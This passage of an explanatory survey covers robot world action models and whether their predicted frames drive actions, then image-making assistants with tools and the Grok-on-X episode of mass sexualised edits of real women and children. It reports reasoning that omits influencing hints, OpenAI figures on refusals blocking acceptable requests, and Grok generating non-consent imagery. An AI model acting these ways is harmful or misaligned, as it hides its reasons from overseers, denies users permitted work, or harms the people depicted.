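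Video Prediction Policy 2 (VPP2) starts from Wan2.1, the generator that DreamZero also uses, and trains it on how objects are handled before adding the part that produces actions. The researchers cut videos of people and robots into clips that each show one complete subtask. An AI model wrote a detailed caption for every clip, naming the hand or gripper, the object and the way the task is done. Wan2.1 then learned to predict frames spread over the whole subtask. Clips of fixed length could teach the model false connections between words and motion, because a clip might show only the reach towards the cup while its caption says that the cup ends up on the shelf.

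The researchers next trained the model to predict a fixed period, eight seconds for robots, and distilled it to work in a single step. They then added an action expert with 0.9 billion weights. Early in this stage, they froze the video model's original weights and adapted it only through LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. One plan takes about 0.22 seconds to compute.

Before the action stage, an AI evaluator judged whether 50 generated robot videos followed their instructions. The original Wan2.1 succeeded in 4% of cases, the largest Cosmos 3 model in 78% and VPP2 in 90%. Training VPP2 on fixed-length clips instead of whole subtasks reduced its success rate to 42%.

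Guo and colleagues trained three policies on the same robot data and tested them on a physical two-armed robot, without training them for the specific tasks. VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, π0.5 in 40.0% and Fast-WAM, another policy based on Wan, in 20.5%. The researchers also compared policies on LIBERO-OOD, which recombines objects, layouts and goals from the ordinary LIBERO tasks into new tasks. Every policy had been trained only on the ordinary tasks.

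| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy (video-based) | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM (video-based) | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT (video-based) | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Temporal Ratio (Mishra and colleagues) | 94.0% | 59.4% |
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 63.9% |

The first three policies almost always complete familiar tasks and almost always fail at recombined ones, where even π0.5 does better. They did not use their video models' broader knowledge of the world to control the robot. VPP2's score shows that this failure is avoidable, but not which part of its method prevented it. Guo and colleagues credit the training on whole subtasks with detailed captions, but they don't compare VPP2 with its video model frozen and unfrozen.

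*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) offers some evidence for adapting the video model first. Its experiments varied the starting weights of the video model and the action policy separately, and most of the gain in control came from first training the video model on the target domain. That training shrank the video loss's corrections to the video model by 95.2%, but shrank the action loss's corrections to it by only 4.0%. The action loss's corrections therefore became about 20 times larger relative to those from the video loss. However, ZERITH then trains both parts together and doesn't freeze either.

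VPP2 still generalises poorly in some conditions. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, it averaged 32.3% after further training, ahead of 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6.9% for π0.5. But on the tasks with unfamiliar instructions, it succeeded in 4.1% of attempts, against 31.0% for Astra. For this benchmark, Guo and colleagues first trained on video alone, then trained the video model and the action expert together.

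## Experiments on whether robots act on the futures they predict

DreamZero, the Cosmos 3 policy and FLUX 3 Action predict video along with their movements, and CoT-VLA draws a goal before it moves. An engineer who converts those predictions into visible frames gets something that looks like the robot's plan. Calling such a frame "faithful" can mean three different things:

- Influence: the robot would have moved differently if the frame had been different.
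- Agreement: the frame shows the movement that the accompanying commands describe.
- Accuracy: the frame matches what the camera records afterwards.

Suppose a WAM predicts a frame of the gripper closed around a cup's handle and issues commands that take the gripper there. If the cup then slides away, the frame agrees with the commands but is inaccurate. If the grasp succeeds, the frame is accurate too. Now suppose an engineer repeats the successful run with the frame replaced by noise, and the gripper moves to the handle exactly as before. The network worked out the movement from the current camera image, so the accurate frame had no influence.

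A predicted frame explains a robot's action only if it influenced that action. For example, a frame of the gripper on a cup's handle explains why the robot took the handle only if a frame of the gripper on the rim would have sent it to the rim. Other uses don't require this influence, such as software that stops the robot when a predicted frame shows the cup toppling, which needs the frames to be accurate.

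UniPi's commands come from its generated video, so the video influences them by design. Most WAMs produce actions from the current camera image as well as the predicted frames, so the predicted frames could have no effect on the actions.

### Adding noise and reversing time

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether predicted video influences a robot's actions in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, a study led by Samsung researchers and released in September. They trained six versions of one WAM that differed in how frames and actions could draw on each other. In two matched pairs, the relevant difference was whether the actions had access to the predicted video. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes after training, the versions with access did better than those without by 16.1 and 14.9 percentage points. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 simulated humanoid tasks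 under conditions like those in training, they did worse by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

The versions in each pair were trained separately, so these gaps can't show what the video does while a robot is moving. Tang and colleagues therefore altered the predicted video at run time in the two policies that had access to it, keeping the weights and the current camera image the same. The video consists of two compressed blocks, one for the nearer future and one for the later. In one test they mixed each block with fixed noise, up to a strength of 0.5, while preserving the average and spread of its values. In the other they swapped the two blocks during the last quarter, the last half or all of the denoising. The table shows the effects of the strongest alterations.

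| Alteration | Test conditions | Change in actions | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | both | under 1% | not substantial |
| Swapped order | like training | 2.30–2.41% | 6.08–11.08 points |
| Swapped order | unlike training | 12.79–14.36% | 24.24–32.37 points |

The noise test also serves as a control for the swap. If any disturbance of the video were enough to harm these policies, noise would have harmed them too. Tang and colleagues conclude that the predicted video influences actions mainly through its order in time and that its exact content matters little.

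The conclusion about content needs qualifying, because noise at a strength of 0.5 leaves much of the original prediction intact, and swapping the blocks also changes content by putting the later scene where the earlier one belongs. If each block held only the gripper's position, 10 mm and then 30 mm, and the noise had a value of 4 in both, an equal mixture would give 7 and 17, so the gripper would still move to the right. Swapping the blocks would give 30 and 10, so it would move to the left. The results fit a policy that uses the rough direction of change in the video and ignores fine detail.

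Other results in the study also suggest that timing matters. Of the six versions, the one that alternates frames and actions in strict time order scored highest on LIBERO-Plus, at 77.3%. A variant that still generated its video in order, but let every action draw on the whole video, reached 79.8%. Tang and colleagues also compared eight ways of compressing images. Encoders that compress several frames together did better on RoboCasa-GR1, while those that compress each frame separately did better on LIBERO-Plus. Timing patterns that an encoder fixes in advance seem to help in familiar scenes but cause errors when the scene changes.

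The researchers also varied the training loss. Imitation alone worked best on RoboCasa-GR1. On LIBERO-Plus, adding video generation raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. Adding inverse and forward dynamics losses as well lowered it to about 77% when they were used from the start of training, but raised it to 83.2% when they were used only for the last fifth.

### Reading a frame as the robot's reason

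Tang and colleagues' results are evidence that the predicted course of events affected the robot's movement, and did so more in unfamiliar scenes. They don't show which details of a predicted frame mattered, so a frame of the gripper on the handle isn't enough to conclude that the robot moved there because it foresaw that grasp. Similarly, if the frame shows the gripper avoiding a crack in the cup, the crack may have had no effect on the commands. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the crack from the frame and see whether the movement changed.

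Language models' written reasoning has a related problem. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The written reasoning often left out something that had influenced the answer, whereas the frames in the Samsung-led study included detail that the actions didn't depend on. In both cases, a reader can't tell from the intermediate step alone what caused the output.

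### Dropping the future at run time

If actions make little use of a predicted frame, generating it wastes time. Yuan, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Fast-WAM* (March 2026) by keeping video prediction in training and removing it when the robot runs. Their model combines Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion weights, and an action expert with 1 billion. In training, it learns to predict both future frames and actions, but it cannot use the future frames to predict the actions. At run time, the video network processes the current image once and the action expert produces the movement.

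The researchers compared Fast-WAM with two versions that generate the future and one that never learned to predict video. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark of more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (no future at run time) | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Frames and actions generated together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Frames first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
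| Fast-WAM without video prediction in training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Removing future prediction at run time lowered scores by at most about one point, while removing it from training lowered them by four to eight. On a physical robot that folded towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far below the other three. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates frames first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of video prediction may be what the network learns from it during training.

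### Where the gap appears

Zhou, Ni and colleagues repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026). They used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings, and their two versions differed only in whether the actions had access to the future video. On ordinary LIBERO the two were again nearly equal, at 97.8% with access and 96.9% without. The gap was wider on LIBERO-Plus, at 67.7% with access and 53.8% without, and with only 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50, at 97.0% and 88.5%.

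The gap was largest on tasks for which the robot had no recorded commands. The researchers trained both versions on three of LIBERO's four task groups and tested them on the fourth, rotating through all four. The version with access to the predicted future succeeded 6.3% of the time, and the version without it 2.1%. When the video network also learned from videos of the missing tasks, without any commands, success rose to 69.9% with access to the future but only 5.9% without it. Learning tasks from video without commands is the benefit Du and colleagues had hoped to get from UniPi.

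However, the finished frames were unnecessary. Generating the video normally takes ten denoising steps, starting from pure noise. Zhou and colleagues ran only the first step and kept its internal features for the rest of the action calculation. On one LIBERO task group, this beat the version without a predicted future by 8.2 to 89.8 points, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points, and on LIBERO-Plus they slightly reduced success.

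The input for that single pass still matters. When the researchers retrained the policy with zeros in place of noise, its average over three tests fell from 94.2% to 54.9%. They attribute the drop to pretraining, in which the video generator learned to turn noise into video but never processed zeros. Their system, Simple-WAM, stops after the first step, and half of its training examples start from pure noise. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for a policy without future prediction. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) describes another WAM that makes a single pass over noisy future tokens. In both designs, an unfinished prediction guides the robot, and the system never produces a finished frame that a person could inspect.

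In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) found a still wider gap when they trained on DROID's varied recordings and tested in new environments. A policy that generated the future before acting succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials, while a Fast-WAM policy with the same video generator succeeded in 9.2%. On a physical robot, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. The Fast-WAM policy sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after a missed grasp. Yet the underlying video model could predict plausible futures in the same environments.

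The knowledge was therefore available, but the actions did not use it enough. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) supports this with an experiment that erased information about the future from the layers of Fast-WAM that feed the action expert. The paper concludes from the change in the actions that Fast-WAM relies only weakly on that information.

Kapoor and colleagues' own system, iWAM, also makes a single pass through the video network, but it is trained with noise matched to the demonstration. Random noise may correspond to a future in which the gripper grasps the rim, while the recorded commands direct it to the handle, so a policy trained on such pairs learns from conflicting examples. To avoid this, iWAM runs each recorded future backwards during training to find the noise that would have produced it. On the robot, it starts from random noise. It succeeded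 in 93.3% of the simulated trials, and a version with faster action generation succeeded in 85.0% of the physical ones.

### One frame three seconds ahead

Wang, An and colleagues (August 2026) argue in *GlanceWAM* that a scene barely changes during one action chunk, so predicting only that far ahead adds little. Their model still generates a future, but much less often. It generates in the background one compressed frame of the scene about three seconds ahead, and reuses it for about four chunks of 0.8 seconds each. Training varies the time between the current image and the future frame, and the action network receives that interval as an input, so it can account for the frame's age. Producing a chunk takes 48 milliseconds.

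The future frame and its timing both clearly influenced GlanceWAM's actions. On RoboCasa's 24 kitchen tasks, in layouts absent from training, a basic version of GlanceWAM succeeded 71.5% of the time. A version that learned to predict video but used no future frame succeeded 64.4% of the time. When the researchers set the future frame to zero in the trained GlanceWAM, success fell to 61.6%. Training had left out the frame a tenth of the time, so the policy had some training without it. When the frame was correct but the stated interval was wrong, success fell to 61.8%.

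In a finer test, the researchers replaced small patches of the predicted frame with the matching patches of the current image and measured how far the actions shifted. The actions shifted most when the patch covered the spot where the gripper was about to touch an object, such as the edge of a cabinet door. The test covered only 12 situations, but of these experiments it comes closest to showing that a particular part of a predicted frame affects a particular movement.

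This result is compatible with the noise test, because noise blurs the whole prediction, while replacing a patch removes the predicted change at one place. GlanceWAM also tolerated blur. Its frames were visibly less sharp with one denoising step than with ten, but its success rate was 71.2% with one step and 71.5% with ten. How far ahead the frame was mattered more. The success rate was 66.3% with a frame 1.4 seconds ahead, 71.6% at 3.0 seconds and 71.1% at 3.8.

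The next table brings together the comparisons between policies with and without a future at run time.

| Study | Test | With future | Without future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | LIBERO, familiar scenes | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues | RoboTwin, scenes like those in training | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | new tasks, known only from video | 69.9% | 5.9% |
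| Wang and colleagues | RoboCasa, new kitchens | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | physical robot, new environments | 80.0% | 13.3% |

Most of the disagreement between studies can be explained by how closely their tests resemble the training data. Half of the RoboTwin tests use randomised scenes, but Fast-WAM had trained on 25,000 demonstrations with similar randomisation, so even those scenes were a familiar type. The current camera image is usually enough to determine the movement in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones the video network's broader knowledge helps, provided that the actions have access to its prediction. The benefit still varies widely between studies, and nobody has explained why the gap is so much larger on DROID than on LIBERO-Plus.

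### Comparing the frames with the commands

WISE, from November 2026, tests whether a WAM's predicted frames agree with its commands. A WAM can generate a frame of a successful grasp alongside commands that would miss. In one example from *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026), the smallest Cosmos 3 model predicted that a banana would stay near the gripper, but the robot's movement pushed it away. In another, the predicted frames showed a yogurt pot moving a long way, but the real pot hardly moved.

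WISE has the WAM generate four candidates, each with frames and commands. An inverse dynamics model infers the commands that would produce the movement in the frames, and software compares them with the commands that the WAM proposed. If L is the average difference between the two, measured in standard deviations of the training data, and G is the share of time steps at which they agree on whether the gripper is open or closed, then

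agreement = ½ · exp(−L) + ½ · G

Suppose the WAM's commands specify a movement of 40 mm to the right, its frames imply 25 mm, and one standard deviation is 20 mm. Then L is 0.75 and exp(−L) is about 0.47. If the gripper commands always match, the agreement score is about 0.74. A candidate whose frames and commands both specify 40 mm scores 1, even if the cup is really 60 mm away. Ahmed and colleagues also treat agreement within a candidate as separate from whether the predicted future comes true.

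WISE adds two more scores, one for whether the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits and one for how much progress the last frame shows. The robot carries out the candidate with the highest total. On ten RoboLab tasks, this raised success from 6% to 24% (from 3 to 12 of 50 attempts). Success was 16% with the agreement score alone and 20% with the progress score alone. On LIBERO, WISE raised DreamZero's success from 75.1% to 78.3% over 2,000 attempts.

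Agreement therefore seems to help in choosing a movement, but less than judging whether the predicted outcome is good. The RoboLab samples are too small to rank the scores. The check also depends on the inverse dynamics model, which can infer the wrong actions from a good video. With WISE, each attempt took about three and a half times as long.

### Comparing the frames with what happened

Accuracy is easier to measure, because a camera records the outcome. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, released in May, compared predicted and recorded frames in compressed form. With d as the average squared difference between them, their score is

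c = exp(−0.1 · d)

so a perfect prediction scores 1. They tested two WAMs, Cosmos-Policy, which generates frames and actions together, and LingBot-VA, which generates the frames first. Successful attempts usually had higher scores than failed ones. A classifier that used only this score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures cover only tasks on which successes had the higher average score, so they overstate how well the method would work on an arbitrary task.

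On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher than successful ones. The robot had stalled, and the WAM correctly predicted a nearly motionless scene. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse. It confirms the worry about dVLA's and Cosmos 3's predictions, that a frame can look accurate because it nearly copies the current image.

A prediction's accuracy can normally be scored only after the robot has moved, which is too late to prevent a mistake. Ruan and colleagues therefore used agreement among predictions instead. The WAM generates eight candidates, software averages their predicted futures, and the robot carries out the candidate whose future is closest to the average. Success rose by 0.7 points to 67.3% on RoboCasa and by 2.8 points to 93.0% on RoboTwin. Each method had about 1,200 attempts on RoboCasa and 500 on RoboTwin, so either gain could be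 due to chance.

Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, measured accuracy early in each attempt instead. They sorted LingBot-VA's attempts into four equal groups by how far its first three predictions differed from the recorded frames. The failure rate rose from 4.9% in the most accurate group to 21.2% in the least accurate. A large early error is therefore a warning sign, but a monitor that stopped every attempt in the least accurate group would interrupt nearly four successful attempts for each failure it caught.

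The researchers then trained a small network to estimate the error before the robot moves, and combined its estimate with a measure of how directly the actions emerge from noise. In difficult RoboTwin scenes, choosing among candidates this way raised the success rate from 55.8% to 60.9%. Picking a candidate at random gave 53.5%, so generating more futures did not help by itself.

An accurate predicted frame can also show a failure. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes an attempt to arrange blocks in which the predicted frames correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order. Like dVLA's pictures of failed attempts, those frames could have let a monitor that knew the right order detect the failure in advance. In another failed attempt, under randomised conditions, the predicted scene differed from what happened, so the frames would have been a poor basis for a warning.

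### Evidence from physical robots

The experiments that altered predicted futures inside a trained policy were all run in simulation. Tang and colleagues used real-robot data, but they tested on recordings from DROID without running a robot. On those recordings, a version that could use predicted video to choose actions came within 0.1 of the recorded command, on a normalised scale, 53.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for a version that couldn't. This is evidence that access to predicted video helps, but it doesn't show how a robot performs when its own errors affect the situations it faces next.

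Physical tests have compared whole policies instead. Kapoor and colleagues ran 20 trials per task, and Zhou and colleagues ran 30. As in simulation, Zhou and colleagues found nearly equal results on familiar tasks and large gaps elsewhere. When lighting, layout or background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a policy without a predicted future. GlanceWAM averaged 79.2% on five physical tasks, compared with 48.0% for Fast-WAM, but the two models use different video generators, so the future frame may not account for the whole gap.

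The controlled studies also used fairly small models. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger ones or for models with extensive robot pretraining. DreamZero's video generator is nearly three times as large as theirs. Zeros and reversed videos are also unlike anything a policy encounters in normal use, so a drop in success may partly result from the unfamiliar input.

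A more convincing test would replace a physical robot's predicted frame with a realistic one showing a different plan, such as gripping the rim instead of the handle, and check whether the robot changes its grasp. The closest result so far is that CoT-VLA performed better when given correct goal images.

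## Chat assistants that make images and use tools

Unlike robot policies, which act through motors, chat assistants act through tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that triggers an action in other software, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. Many of these assistants also make pictures. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. An assistant may use different networks to make pictures and to call tools, even though the user sees a single assistant.

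### Native image generation in GPT-4o

Before March 2025, ChatGPT made pictures by writing a prompt and passing it to DALL·E 3, a separate diffusion model. Any detail missing from the prompt was lost, as happens when a planner sends a robot controller only a sentence. If a user uploaded a photograph of a cracked blue cup and asked to see it on a shelf, the chat model had to describe the crack in words. DALL·E 3 then drew a crack that fit the description but might not match the one in the photograph.

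OpenAI replaced this arrangement in GPT-4o with image generation that it called native. OpenAI explains in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it trained on the joint distribution of online images and text, and that GPT-4o can build on text and images already in the chat. The model can therefore work from the conversation itself, without a written prompt in between, so the shape of the crack can come from the photograph. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

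GPT-4o's "native" image generation may have used more than one network to produce the pixels. OpenAI's *Præsentation af 4o-billedgenerering* (2025), the Danish version of the announcement, includes the prompt for a demonstration picture of a woman writing on a whiteboard. She proposes one big transformer for text, pixels and sound, then suggests working with compressed images and adding "a powerful decoder". Her diagram runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, and finally to pixels. The prompt isn't a technical specification, but outside evidence also points to diffusion. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which kind of decoder had made a picture, and its results suggested that GPT-4o used diffusion for the last step.

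### What the system card addendum disclosed

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new image generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT". "Autoregressive" means that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The new risks OpenAI lists come from the generator's new ability to alter uploaded photographs, make pictures that pass for photographs, and draw diagrams with readable instructions, including for weapons.

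The same document refers to "a call to the 4o image generation tool". The chat model could refuse to make that call. If it made the call, classifiers could block the prompt, and a separate monitoring model checked the finished picture. Software could therefore stop a request between the conversation and the picture, even though OpenAI called the generator native. A tool call alone doesn't prove that two models are involved, because the same weights could both make the call and generate the picture.

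OpenAI measured how much the chat model's refusals added to its other image safeguards, using thousands of conversations in which human testers had tried to get forbidden pictures. Refusals raised the share of results within policy from 95.5% to 97.1%, but they also cut the share of acceptable requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts modelled on everyday use, refusals changed each figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

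OpenAI later sold the generator to developers under the name gpt-image-1. In *OpenAI*, a blog post on that release, Willison described the model as a variant of GPT-4o and complained that the name didn't indicate this. An image model with its own name may therefore be closely related to the chat model.

### How current assistants make pictures

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, accepts text and images as input but outputs only text, according to its reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*. To get a picture, a developer names two models in the request, for example GPT-6 Astra for the conversation and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst for the image. According to OpenAI's guide to the image tool, the main model decides when to call the tool and rewrites the user's prompt, and the tool then returns the finished picture.

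This resembles the old arrangement with DALL·E 3, except that the separate image model can now receive pictures from the conversation, such as the photograph of the cracked cup, as well as words.

OpenAI also treats the image models as separate when it assesses their dangers. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, it reasons that they pose no meaningful risk of AI self-improvement because they can't create and execute code in the way self-improvement would require. To test their knowledge of biology and hacking, OpenAI had them draw pictures containing their working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached the company's "High" threshold in either field.

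Some image products can also use tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and plan before it draws. A request for a poster of tomorrow's weather can therefore involve a search, some written reasoning and a picture. OpenAI attributes the planning to its "reasoning stack" but doesn't specify which weights handle each part.

OpenAI's newest models are less well documented. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and its current image models, GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst, have their own names. The arrangement is probably the same as for GPT-6 Astra, but the statement that the main model outputs only text was made about GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra.

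Google appears not to have disclosed whether Gemini 4's pictures and tool calls come from the same weights, and its earlier products don't settle the question. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, notes that Gemini offered built-in image output before GPT-4o did. But Google has also sold image generators under separate names, such as Gemini 3 Pro Image. The Decoder reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro, like ChatGPT Images 2.0, reasons before it draws. Either one network or several could produce that behavior.

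| Assistant | Do pictures and tool calls come from the same weights? |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025) | OpenAI called image generation native to the model, but didn't publish the full design |
| GPT-6 Astra | no, a separate GPT Image model makes the pictures |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not confirmed, probably separate models |
| Gemini 4 | undisclosed |

The base versions of Cosmos 3 are therefore a better example of one network that draws and acts than the best-known chat assistants. Knowing that an assistant is "one model" might still not settle whether it writes and draws with the same weights, since BAGEL has separate weights for each.

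### From a drawing to a published page

Separate models can still work together on one task. Suppose a potter asks an assistant built on GPT-6 Astra for a web page that sells handmade cups. The potter has connected the assistant to an image model, a private computer for running code, and a hosting account.

| Step | Output | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw the design | a picture, from the image model | stays in the conversation, and can return as input |
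| 2. Write the code | text, from the main model | stays in the conversation or on the private computer |
| 3. Open the page and look at it | a tool call | a screenshot returns as input |
| 4. Correct the page | new code and another tool call | a new screenshot returns as input |
| 5. Publish | a tool call | changes something outside, because anyone can now visit the page |

The drawing in step 1 shows a price under each cup, but in step 3's screenshot of what the code produces, the price covers the cup's handle. The main model compares the two images, adds some space above the price and takes another screenshot. The drawing works like a robot's goal image, and the screenshot like its camera view. Steps 3 and 4 form a closed loop, although nothing outside the private computer has changed yet.

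The calls in steps 3 and 5 are both text from the same weights and may look almost the same. The first is a request for the software to open the page on the private computer, and the second is a request to copy the page to a public server. If the potter had never connected the hosting account, the model could write the same call in step 5, but nobody else would see the page.

Step 5 can also change the picture's effect without running the image model again. If the assistant used part of the drawing as the page's banner, that part moves from a private chat to a public website, where it might lead a visitor to order a cup.

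### Predicting the next screen

An assistant can see a mistake in a screenshot only after making it, which is fine for a misplaced price in a private preview but not for a purchase. Some researchers therefore have computer-use agents (models that operate software by clicking and typing) predict the next screen before they click. In the notation for robots, this is forward dynamics, p(f | o, a), where o is the current screen, a is the click and f is the next screen.

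In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested whether ordinary language models could predict which page would follow an action. They showed each model a web page, an action and two candidates for the next page. The models chose correctly about 55% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing and 83% for people.

The researchers then trained a language model on recorded actions and their results. Since most of a page usually stays the same, the model learned to describe only what would change. The agent proposes several actions, this world model describes the likely result of each in words, and another model scores how far each result would advance the task. The agent then takes the action with the best score. In the potter's case, the world model might predict that one button opens a preview and another puts the page online.

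The system was tested on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Predicting the results of actions raised the success rate from 12.8% to 16.6% for an agent based on GPT-4o, and from 9.4% to 13.5% for one based on the smaller GPT-4o mini. Both agents were weak by late-2026 standards. A stronger agent makes fewer bad clicks that a prediction could prevent, so it might gain less.

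A rival method did better by trying actions on the site itself and going back when they didn't help. It raised GPT-4o's score from 15.0% to 19.2%. But an agent can't go back after it has sent an email or paid for something, so prediction is most useful for those actions.

The world model in this experiment writes text, whereas *ViMo* (2025) predicts the next screen of a phone app as a picture. It handles graphics and lettering separately, because an error of a few pixels can make a word unreadable. A predicted screen is similar to a robot's predicted camera frame, but it is less informative because a screen may not show everything a click does. A camera pointed at a cup will usually show whether the cup fell. After a click on "Publish", the screen may show only "Your page is live" while the hosting service also emails everyone on the potter's mailing list, so an accurate prediction of the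 screen would miss the emails.

### What account access adds in Dots

OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents inside ChatGPT. At first they came only with more expensive plans, starting at $100 a month for individuals. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December 2026. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things without a new request each time, depending on which accounts its user has connected. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race*.

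A Dot isn't a single network either. OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, but Forlini describes a newer system that sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. A Dot may use a different model to answer an email today than it used yesterday, while keeping the same accounts and permissions.

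Suppose the potter asks ChatGPT for a picture of a new cup with the price underneath, and the image model prints £12 instead of £21. If the picture only appears in the chat, the potter notices the mistake and asks for another. If a Dot has access to the potter's email and attaches the same file to a message for 400 customers, some of them will expect to pay £12. The image and the weights that produced it are the same in both cases, but access to the email account lets the mistake affect other people.

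OpenAI's image checks wouldn't catch a cup with the wrong price, because they screen for content that breaks its policies. They do that fairly well. In a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 1.09% of the results from GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst were unsafe pictures that got past every safeguard. A picture with the wrong price could still do harm, depending on who receives it.

The checks on the Dot's actions are better suited to the problem. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, research that a Dot starts on its own is read-only until a later action passes the usual permission checks. A Dot could therefore read the potter's customer list while preparing a message, but would need permission to send it. Users can also write their own rules and require approval for particular actions, and OpenAI adds an automatic review (Tom's Guide, *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots*, 2026).

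Approval helps only if the person looks at what the Dot is about to send. A potter who has approved 50 correct messages may not check the price in the next one, and a rule that lets the Dot email customers without asking removes the check. Grok's account on X published generated images with no human review.

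## Grok on X: generated images published by an automated account

Grok is a chat assistant from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In a public post, X users can ask Grok's account to answer a question or alter a picture, and software automatically posts the result as a public reply. Around the turn of 2026, many people used the account to get sexualised edits of photographs of real women and children. Anyone could see the edits, including the people in the photographs.

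### From the first reports to the restrictions

xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) announced a new image model for Grok on X and said that users would soon be able to edit their own pictures with it. The misuse began well before it became widespread. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the tools behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a 404 Media report of the same behaviour from May 2025.

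Requests surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a generated picture of himself in swimwear. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from the account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." A language model writes the account's replies, so although the post reads like an admission by the company, it doesn't by itself establish that anyone at xAI wrote or approved it.

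On 8 January X limited image creation through the account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that this change covered the account's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, and that some people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate such images on 15 January. A week after that, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

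xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, has since restricted the separate service as well. But *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), a news report from October, mentions tests by Reuters in which Grok kept producing sexualised images of people, even when the user had said that the person did not consent.

### Estimates of scale

Besides The New York Times, two organisations estimated the scale from samples. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. The other was AI Forensics, whose *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used posts from between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly.

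| Source | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | one AI model found images of women and another found sexual images; people checked a selection | at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images, 29 December–8 January | a broad definition of "sexualised", which included swimwear; extrapolation to all images | about 65%, or just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |
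| AI Forensics | over 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | Google's Gemini estimated ages | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

The two totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women, while CCDH also counted men and children. Most of AI Forensics' sampling period came before the surge, which suggests that such edits were already common, but much of its sample could have come from the final two days.

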